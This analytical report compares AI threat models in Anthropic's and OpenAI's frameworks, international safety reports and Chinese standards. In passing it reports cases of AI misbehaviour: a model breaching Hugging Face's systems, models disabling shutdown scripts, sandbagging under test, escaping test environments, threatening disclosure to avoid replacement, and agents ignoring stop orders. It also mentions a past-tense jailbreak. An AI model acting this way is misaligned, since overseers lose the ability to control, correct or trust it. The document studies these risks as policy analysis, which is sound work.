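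For novices, OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as free models improve. In the earlier example of the 100 novices, the new model's uplift would stay at 15 points instead of dropping to 2, however good the free models became.

Competitors matter again when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, because its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and it remains more protective than the competitor. A careless competitor can therefore lead OpenAI to weaken its defences without changing its list of attackers, much as it can with Anthropic.

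OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its compliance with a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It describes similar attackers but counts far smaller harms.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | People with basic technical training, well-funded teams, state-backed users, insiders | Novices, experts, professional hackers, insiders | Novices, small organisations, experts, insiders |
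| The model as adversary | Sabotage by a trusted system | A misaligned model that causes severe harm by itself | A model that humans can't reliably direct, change or shut down |
| Baseline | AI models of 2023, for new weapons | Tools of 2021 for weapons; researchers' work in 2024 for self-improvement | Tools of 2021, for biological and chemical weapons |
| Harm that counts | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |

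The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which dangers to track, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. When two frameworks name the same attackers, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each company had made its list independently.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's categories of people have begun to fit less well as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the first model the company places at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An attacker with such a model needs a goal and access but little skill. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had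 specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI was already rewriting that framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite in August, after another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attacker was the model and the victim was a different company, so tests that measured only how much a model helps a malicious customer would have missed the danger.

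### Who counts as a trusted user

If a model is too dangerous to sell to everyone, a developer can sell it only to customers it trusts. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

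The published criteria for trust are short. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would judge potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and on whether their use was beneficial. Its 2025 policy added that other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and logging, must make up for the missing safeguards. The criteria include no nationality test, but a security company in Shenzhen or a hospital laboratory in Nairobi couldn't tell from them whether it would qualify.

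OpenAI has a similar category, which it calls trust-based access. A developer has to support the claim that the people who get the model won't use it for severe harm. Possible evidence includes an established customer relationship, identity checks, and measures to stop banned users from opening new accounts. OpenAI can also give customers different levels of access, for example by varying how many requests they can make or whether they can fine-tune the model.

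These checks assess the applicant's intentions at the time of application. An approved organisation can still have disgruntled employees or have its passwords stolen. Approval therefore creates a new group of insiders outside the developer, so monitoring matters at least as much as vetting.

There is a little encouraging evidence on misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. But the paper covers only cases that Anthropic detected and chose as notable, all from before version 5.2 came out.

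OpenAI does not specify a nationality for attackers, but its approach to trusted access seems to assume one for defenders. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI wants "trusted actors across society" to have defensive tools, and one of its aims is to protect "our national security". The company's head of national security policy wrote the foreword.

### What the two companies leave out

Neither company claims that its framework covers every harm. Anthropic handles other dangers through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and OpenAI has usage rules and investigators. A framework adds thresholds that can delay a release or require stronger safeguards. Harms outside the framework have no such threshold, even if the company bans them.

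To include a danger in its safety framework, OpenAI requires it to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Together, these criteria favour sudden disasters that testers already know how to measure, though each sounds reasonable on its own. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a lower research category partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It dropped persuasion altogether, saying that persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

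In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion often calls for a wider response but denies that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". He notes that the first version of the framework had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act on a belief. Persuasion has since returned in the compliance document, where OpenAI lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is fair for influence campaigns, which depend on accounts and audiences as much as on the model, but under this approach no test result would hold back a highly manipulative model.

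The omissions look larger when compared with what Anthropic's investigators found. Their report covers cyber operations, surveillance, influence operations, scams and fraud, conventional weapons, biological misuse and distillation. Only biological misuse has an obvious place among the four thresholds in version 3.4. The absence of cyber-attacks is surprising, since the 2025 policy listed them as a danger under continuing assessment. The threshold on automated research mentions weapons development, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under it. Surveillance and fraud already have victims, though they may not threaten civilisation.

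Neither company lists a government that lawfully obtains a model and uses it against its own population, a danger that critics of the industry rank among the most serious. Anthropic does consider state-backed users and thieves, and it mentions government as a place where a misaligned model might one day commit sabotage.

It is also hard to tell how much risk either company would accept from the attackers it does name, because neither gives a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI gives figures for how bad a harm must be, and Anthropic describes it in words. Anthropic asks for "a strong argument" that an attacker won't become "significantly more likely" to succeed, and OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Gekker and colleagues' invented power-station test had an arbitrary threshold of 10%, but anyone could check it. Anthropic concedes that two developers could disagree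 widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, which is part of its argument for outside judges.

The victims appear only as totals. A death counts the same wherever it happens, but a dollar threshold gives more weight to places with larger economies. A country that produces $50 billion a year could lose a full year's output without reaching the economic damage that OpenAI counts as severe in its main framework. Losing about a week's output would reach the $1 billion threshold in the compliance document.

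## The view that the gravest risks are shared by every country

A pathogen built with an AI model's help would cross borders no matter who trained the model. Malicious code often reaches computers its author didn't target, and an AI system that nobody could switch off would endanger its makers' allies and rivals alike. People who hold this view think governments need the same facts about these dangers even if they disagree about nearly everything else. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which called many AI risks "inherently international in nature", a phrase quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

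The Bletchley summit also led to the main text of this view, the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which synthesises research published before December 2025. It contains no specific policy recommendations, which is probably why governments that want different things can all use it. Officials in Beijing and London could accept the same estimate of how much a model helps a novice and still respond differently.

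### Three classes of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about. Malicious use is deliberate harm through fraud, sexual deepfakes, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions can cause harm without anyone intending it. They range from everyday failures, such as an invented legal precedent, to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and the report covers two of them, disruption of the labour market and erosion of people's ability to make their own choices.

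A threat model built around a human attacker therefore fits only some of the risks in the report. For loss of control to occur, Bengio and colleagues write, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the chance. The tendency could arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

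An AI system's opportunity to do harm depends on what people connect it to and what they permit it to do, and these are local decisions. One country might let an agent run part of its electricity grid while its neighbour refuses, so the same model could be riskier in the first country, even if both would suffer from the result. Experts also disagree about the danger. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not yet cause a loss of control, but newer models can do more.

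### Criminals, states and novices

The evidence on attackers is strongest for cyber-attacks. Underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. AI developers have caught state-associated groups using their models to analyse known software flaws and write code for hacking tools. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with humans making only the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues still could not tell whether AI had made attacks more common overall, because better detection would also raise the count. They knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but that looks out of date since an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face in 2026.

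The chapter on cyber-attacks names no state. Nominees from China, Ukraine and several American allies reviewed the text, so naming states might have caused trouble, though the text includes no such explanation. Remler, who wants to know which government is behind a system, would see this as leaving out the most important fact.

Discussion of biological weapons mostly concerns novices. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But early uplift studies found little or no effect, and most of their results were statistically insignificant. A later trial found that AI gave substantial help, compared with using the internet alone, on harmless stand-ins for steps in acquiring a bioweapon. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Novices would still need equipment,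 regulated materials and practical skill. Experts dispute whether AI mainly brings in newcomers or makes people with existing expertise more efficient.

Secrecy and law limit what researchers can learn about these risks. Testing whether AI helps people make a weapon could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, especially on how states use AI. The public evidence is therefore better on novices than on states, but this does not show which is more dangerous. Secrecy also leaves readers of a shared assessment unequally informed. A government with a large intelligence service can add what it knows in secret, while many smaller countries have little beyond the published text.

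### What tests before release can miss

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a good test result guarantees little, and describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in use. In one study, fine-tuning models to sound warm or empathetic raised their error rates by 10–30 percentage points, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The errors included unsafe medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. In another case, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

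Models that can tell they are being tested are a problem for every government that relies on the results. During one evaluation, o3's written reasoning included the question "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

Safeguards can also fail when a user writes in a language that is rare in the training data. This complicates the idea of a common danger, because a test in English may reveal little about how well the same model's safeguards work in Amharic. Bengio and colleagues accept that risks may appear differently from country to country, and that the level of risk people find acceptable may vary by region. A shared report can estimate how likely a harm is, but it can't settle how much of it a country should tolerate. Theirs also relies on the assumptions of AI companies. Its examples of threat modelling in practice come from Meta and Anthropic, and much of its evidence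 on misuse comes from developers' own investigations.

### Who wrote the report and who declined to back it

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. The countries include China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Bengio has confirmed that the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version, for reasons that remain unclear.

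The decision fits a broader change in American policy. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* A month later, NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the British government planned to showcase the report, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). A summary of evidence without recommendations is hardly global governance, but a government that expects shared evidence to lead to shared rules might prefer to avoid both.

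The report probably lost little knowledge from the US government's absence, because many of the writers work at American universities and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It more likely lost influence, since Washington has more power over those companies than any other government does.

Countries on the panel have less say than the long list suggests. Their nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content, so a nominee from Rwanda could comment on a chapter but could not insist on a new one. Nearly all the named writers work in North America or Europe. The secretariat is based at UK AISI and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, called the first edition a "U.K. government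 report", which goes too far given the writers' independence.

### The harms left to the United Nations

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition drops them to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that a careful synthesis is most useful where scientific understanding is most limited, and say that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, would consider the broader harms.

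Some division of labour is sensible, but "emerging" is a loose criterion. Sexual deepfakes and job losses stayed in scope, though neither is obviously newer than bias. UK AISI had also said a year earlier that it would not focus on bias. There is no evidence that the secretariat imposed its priorities, but the overlap makes it harder to treat the narrower scope as a purely scientific choice.

The UN panel had published nothing when the narrower edition came out in February. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July, and United Nations (2026) promises the first comprehensive report for 2027. The panel's 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China, serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

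| Subject | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks and loss of control | A section on each | Covered more briefly |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A full section | Brief, and listed as a gap in the evidence |
| Bias and privacy | Outside its focus | Covered as human rights |
| Environmental harm | Outside its focus | Covered, with uneven evidence |
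| Copyright | Outside its focus | Passing mentions |
| Languages and children's rights | No section on either | Covered at some length |

The UN panel therefore covers most of what the other report dropped, with copyright as the main exception. Some of its examples are as serious as anything in a company's safety framework. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

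The panel shares the concern about novices and runaway agents, but it is also concerned about governments and businesses that use AI to monitor whole populations. It warns that companies largely design the safety tests that others use to judge them, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. A scam in East Africa, for example, might use a local language and a mobile-money service that the model's developer never considered. Mila notes that the panel does not address military AI or autonomous weapons.

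The argument that someone else would cover the missing harms is mostly right for reports but less convincing for testing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have no threshold for a model that mistranslates a prescription or helps a government monitor its citizens, and a second report would not add one to them.

### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China and the West. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, likens them to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to confront the danger of nuclear weapons. The first statement, from Oxford in 2023, called for global action. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists three later statements. Participants recommended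 red lines for AI development in Beijing in 2024, called AI safety a "global public good" in Venice later that year, and addressed misalignment in Shanghai in 2025.

The fifth meeting, in London, turned to human attackers. Its declaration asks states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyber-attacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

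The three projects agree partly because they involve some of the same people, so their statements are weaker independent confirmation than they look. Bengio is a founding member of the dialogues, chair of one report and co-chair of the other. The other founders, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. It still matters that scientists from rival countries will sign the same list of dangers, particularly as Yao also helps lead China's AI safety institute.

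Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), proposes organising the talks around the report's three classes of risk. The Chinese version, from CISS, proposes starting with misuse, including joint work against terrorists and criminal gangs, and a voluntary list of unacceptable AI cyber activities. Xiao also cites reports that an open-source model from Zhipu, the Chinese company whose newest model the House committees presented as a danger, helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face.

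Terrorists and gangs are a practical place to start, because neither government has to accuse the other. The state-linked hackers in Bengio and colleagues' report are much harder to discuss, and a threat model limited to non-state attackers would leave them out.

Many governments may also have other priorities. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, while governments alone put capacity-building first. Governments may still care as much about safety, since a country with nobody able to test a frontier model has to rely on another country's judgment of what is dangerous.

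## China's evaluations: political content, public order and loss of control

China has its own standards, risk lists and benchmarks, so it doesn't have to rely on another country's judgement of what is dangerous. They cover the risk that an AI system will spread content the authorities consider harmful to the state, public order or other people, and the separate risk that it will help an attacker or escape human control. Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for protection against both, which can be translated as "safety" or "security". Testing is more settled for content, where companies work to a numerical pass mark.

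### The test for public chatbots

The pass mark comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. The GB/T in its number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but companies can hardly ignore it, because it supports the registration procedure for generative AI services. Its 2024 predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, contained an instruction for companies to submit a safety assessment when they registered.

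The new standard mainly applies to services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". As that phrase shows, much of the threat model concerns systems that can change what many people think or get them to act together. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, and companies must write a minimum number of test questions for each.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
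|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to mental health | 140 |
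| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless medical or financial answers | 40 |

Discrimination has the largest minimum number of questions, so the test is not solely political censorship. But the minimums add up to 1,130 and the bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, which leaves each company considerable freedom over the other 870 or more. The keyword lists that companies use for filtering must contain more entries for the political group, at least 200 per risk compared with 100 for discrimination.

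Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and check the model's answers by hand, then do the same with software. A model passes if at least 90% of its answers contain none of the 31 risks. Every failure counts the same, whether the model calls for an uprising or insults the elderly. A model could therefore fail every question about one risk and still pass. If that risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, the model would lose only about 2.5 percentage points.

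A separate, stricter test measures refusals. Companies keep two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second.

The permitted questions must cover China's system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that refused all political questions would fail. To pass, a chatbot has to discuss these subjects within the limits, which probably shapes what users read more than refusals would.

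The standard guards against threats from users, training data and the models themselves. Companies must watch for illegal or "unhealthy" input and suspend users who keep entering it. They may not collect training data from any source where more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or unhealthy. If they use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. They must also check their models for backdoors, as an American buyer might want done with a Chinese model.

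The 31 risks do not include helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer, or a model resisting being switched off. A chatbot could therefore pass the whole test and still be dangerous in the ways that worry Anthropic or OpenAI. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

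### The official framework and loss of control

Most of the missing dangers appear in a second document from the same committee, TC260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 published this document, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0发布* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator keeps its influence over AI policy partly through the framework's yearly updates.

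The framework isn't law. In the state television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company.

China's AI safety governance framework has included loss of control from the start. The 2024 version listed it close to "risks of challenging traditional social order", as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) shows, and sorted risks by kind without ranking their severity. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. That version also introduced principles for grading a risk by where people use the system, its capabilities and how widely it has spread, and version 3.0 keeps them.

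TC260 calls for prompt action on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. An American defence planner or an AI company would probably write a narrower list. The committee also calls innovation and development the "first priority", so its framework is not an argument for halting AI development.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by a trusted system covers much of the misbehaviour that TC260 describes. TC260 says a model might take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of models that deliberately did worse after detecting that they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

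TC260 describes a person who can launch a complex cyber-attack by typing instructions in ordinary language, and an AI agent that is given a legitimate task but attacks something without being told to.

TC260 also lists a foreign threat, the supply-chain risk that "individual countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut others off from chips, software and services. It doesn't name the United States but clearly means it. A measure that the United States adopts for its own security is thus a threat to AI security in China's framework. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) adds that Chinese authorities see closed American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, as a national security risk. TC260 makes a related technical complaint that the developer of a closed model sets its safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

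It is also fair about open models, even though most of the leading ones are Chinese. It warns that their safeguards can be removed, much as Remler and the House committees do.

CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that officials want companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results and regulators to make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, admitted that contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards still lack regular professional testing. He admitted this even though companies have had to test for backdoors since November 2025.

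### Tests for frontier risks

Chinese researchers outside the regulator have gone further in setting thresholds for severe dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published version 2.0 of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2026. The original, from July 2025, divides each danger into the setting where a model operates, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. The source can be a malicious person or the model itself. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing a "red line" means suspending development or deployment.

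The laboratory's 2025 tests found no model over a red line, but most were past the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework a few months earlier. The models tested are now old. In August 2026, Wagner and Lindblad covered an update to a monitor of frontier risks for Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Their heading stated that the monitor's indices had risen "severalfold".

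The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) runs a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench, which tests agents as well as chatbots. Testers give models long tasks and put them in simulated operating systems, databases and other settings where they can use tools. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, report that some models exceeded their permissions and some didn't stop when a human told them to. They give no rates, so it is hard to tell whether these failures were rare or common. But the failure to stop is what TC260 means by loss of control, and it doesn't depend on Chinese politics.

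### What a Chinese-led international report ranks first

Qiao and colleagues led that report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, which published it in November 2026. The contributors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and people from the British Standards Institution, the French group SaferAI, Smart Africa and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Alibaba, Huawei, Weibo and the website of the *People's Daily* also took part. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference. The *International AI Safety Report* had a similar arrangement, with mostly Western writers and reviewers from many countries.

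The report sorts risks into five areas according to their effects:

- misuse and crime, such as fraud, cyber-attacks and access to dangerous knowledge
- information integrity, meaning false or misleading content that damages public debate and trust
- critical systems, where AI fails or comes under attack in hospitals, banks or power grids
- social cognition and structure, such as effects on jobs, schooling and independent judgement
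- catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control and self-replication

Qiao and colleagues rank the first three as the most pressing because they already do a lot of harm. Part of their evidence is an OECD database of incidents and hazards reported in the news, which had about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than that for the first eight months of 2026. They warn that changes in press coverage can change these totals. A database built from news stories is also bound to contain more deepfakes than laboratory near-misses.

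The place given to information integrity is the clearest difference from Anthropic's and OpenAI's main frameworks, neither of which has a threshold for manipulation. But the report's main example, which most supporters of democracy would accept, is a deepfake video from before Ireland's 2025 presidential election that falsely claimed the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The platform took it down.

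Qiao and colleagues rank present harms high, but they also take catastrophe seriously. They set priorities by how urgent a risk is and how bad its consequences could be. They recommend a quick response to fraud. For dangers that are both urgent and hard to reverse, they recommend capability tests before deployment and a way for humans to take over afterwards. They write that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee of controlling superintelligence, and they advise caution with research that could lead towards it until such a guarantee exists.

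Much of the evidence they cite here is American: the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's experiments in which models threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid replacement, and METR's measurements of the length of tasks agents can complete. Chinese concern about loss of control therefore depends a good deal on what American companies choose to disclose. It would be a more useful check on those companies if it rested on more Chinese tests like the one in Beijing.

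The report leaves out military uses. Qiao and colleagues accept that these are an important part of AI safety and say only that they fall outside the research focus. The UN panel made the same choice, so it isn't peculiar to China, and foreign experts would probably have found it harder to join a report on the Chinese or American armed forces. As a result, the threats considered do not include a state at war, one of the most dangerous users of AI.

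### A threat model that both countries share

Chinese and Western researchers agree most readily about the threat from criminals and terrorists. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on AI misuse by such groups, followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026) reports that in April the scientists who met in London warned that non-state attackers with little skill could have some state-level hacking methods within a year.

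Moonshot acted on this fear in October 2026. When it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyber-attacks to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The content standard didn't require the removal, since hacking isn't among the 31 risks.

The method suits an open-weight model like this one, whose weights Moonshot published in November. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals, but can't so easily restore knowledge it never had. An attacker with the right material could still train the model on some of that knowledge.

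The effect was modest. The model's failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Even after the removal, the new model is therefore far more useful to a hacker than the old one. Some of what Moonshot removed would probably also have helped defenders. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence.

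One developer's decision is also weak evidence about the rest of the industry. Wagner and Lindblad report that China's AI regulator drew attention to biological risks in September, but Remler had found no published tests for them by Chinese developers. Chinese and Western official documents may now be more alike than the tests that Chinese and Western companies publish.

### Safety or censorship

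The agreement does not extend to political speech. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best case for Taiwanese independence, and it refuses. An assessor using the Chinese standard could count this as a correct refusal, because incitement to separatism is one of the standard's 31 risks. Remler would count it as censorship, and CAISI treats a model's repetition of Beijing's political narratives as a fault. If the user then gets an answer with a jailbreak, TC260 would call the jailbreak an attack that made the model produce illegal information, while someone in Taipei might say it fixed the model.

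Critics object that China presents political control as safety. In *2026*, a post on Chinese AI policy, the translator Cowhig (2026) says he thinks talk of an AI doomsday is a distraction. He stresses that Chinese leaders want AI to help build a country guided by Xi Jinping Thought, and he describes a recent Chinese training corpus as a way to keep data "ideologically pure". His post offers an interpretation more than evidence, but the standard supports part of it. The standard lists harm to the "national image" alongside terrorism and counts it towards the same pass mark as a breach of privacy. A company's score therefore partly measures political obedience, even if the company advertises it as a measure of safety.

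The best defence of China's list is that every government limits what a public service may say, and that the list mostly protects people. At least 21 of the 31 risks concern discrimination, commercial wrongs and the rights of others, and some of the political risks, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred, would be on most countries' lists. TC260 treats security as "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable". On that view, a rumour that starts a riot and a software fault that stops a train are both security failures, so it makes sense to test for both. Western institutions also limit what they count as security, though in different ways. UK AISI left bias out of its work, and a Chinese assessor could fairly ask why a model that insults an ethnic minority should count as safe.

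This is a good defence of most of the list, but not of the national image. A deepfake about an election deceives voters and a leaked medical record hurts a patient, but an accurate report of an official's crimes may harm only the national image. Qiao and colleagues define information integrity by whether content is false or misleading, which an outsider can at least try to check. The domestic standard also covers false information, but it adds categories in which a true answer may still fail, and in those the test protects the state from its own citizens.

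The loss-of-control work doesn't have this problem, because a test of whether an agent stops when told to measures the same thing in Beijing and London. Results under the content standard would be much more useful if companies published one for each of the 31 risks instead of a single pass rate. Readers abroad could then use the figures for discrimination and privacy and ignore the one for the national image.

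## The view that developers and their own governments are the threat

Some Western critics think evaluations in their own countries also protect the powerful, though less openly than China's content standard does. Governments run the testing institutes, and companies test their own products. The critics think neither has much reason to look for harm it might cause.

Critics can find support for this view in the published documents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks set no threshold for abuse by a lawful government, and the UN panel and the Chinese-led report for the World Internet Conference leave out military uses. None of these documents includes among its adversaries an army that buys a model legitimately and kills the wrong people with its help.

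### The argument from safety engineering

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, makes this case in the most detail. It begins with nuclear power and with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis.

Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should only estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would harm. Society, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much of that risk to bear, and that limit is the threshold above which somebody must act. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

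Once a threshold exists, engineers can show whether they have met it. On one established scale, the strictest level allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system in a particular setting is safe enough by that measure.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies kept this vocabulary but changed its meaning. They call this "safety revisionism". "Safety" came to mean that a model follows its developer's intentions or lacks dangerous capabilities. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has set, but Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the target. In other documents, companies promise that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but attach no number to the promise.

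Companies could do this, they argue, because no public body had decided how much AI risk was acceptable. The companies decided this themselves and justified their haste by citing a race with China. The Defense Department's January 2026 strategy, which put speed ahead of alignment, came out after their paper and fits their argument well.

Khlaaf and Myers West end their argument with military use. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. They criticise it for testing broad capabilities instead of applying the military's own safety procedures, and for handing over to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" when it ended. They also cite reports from Gaza that Israeli forces used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, a language the models handled poorly, and used the results to help choose targets. One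 Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

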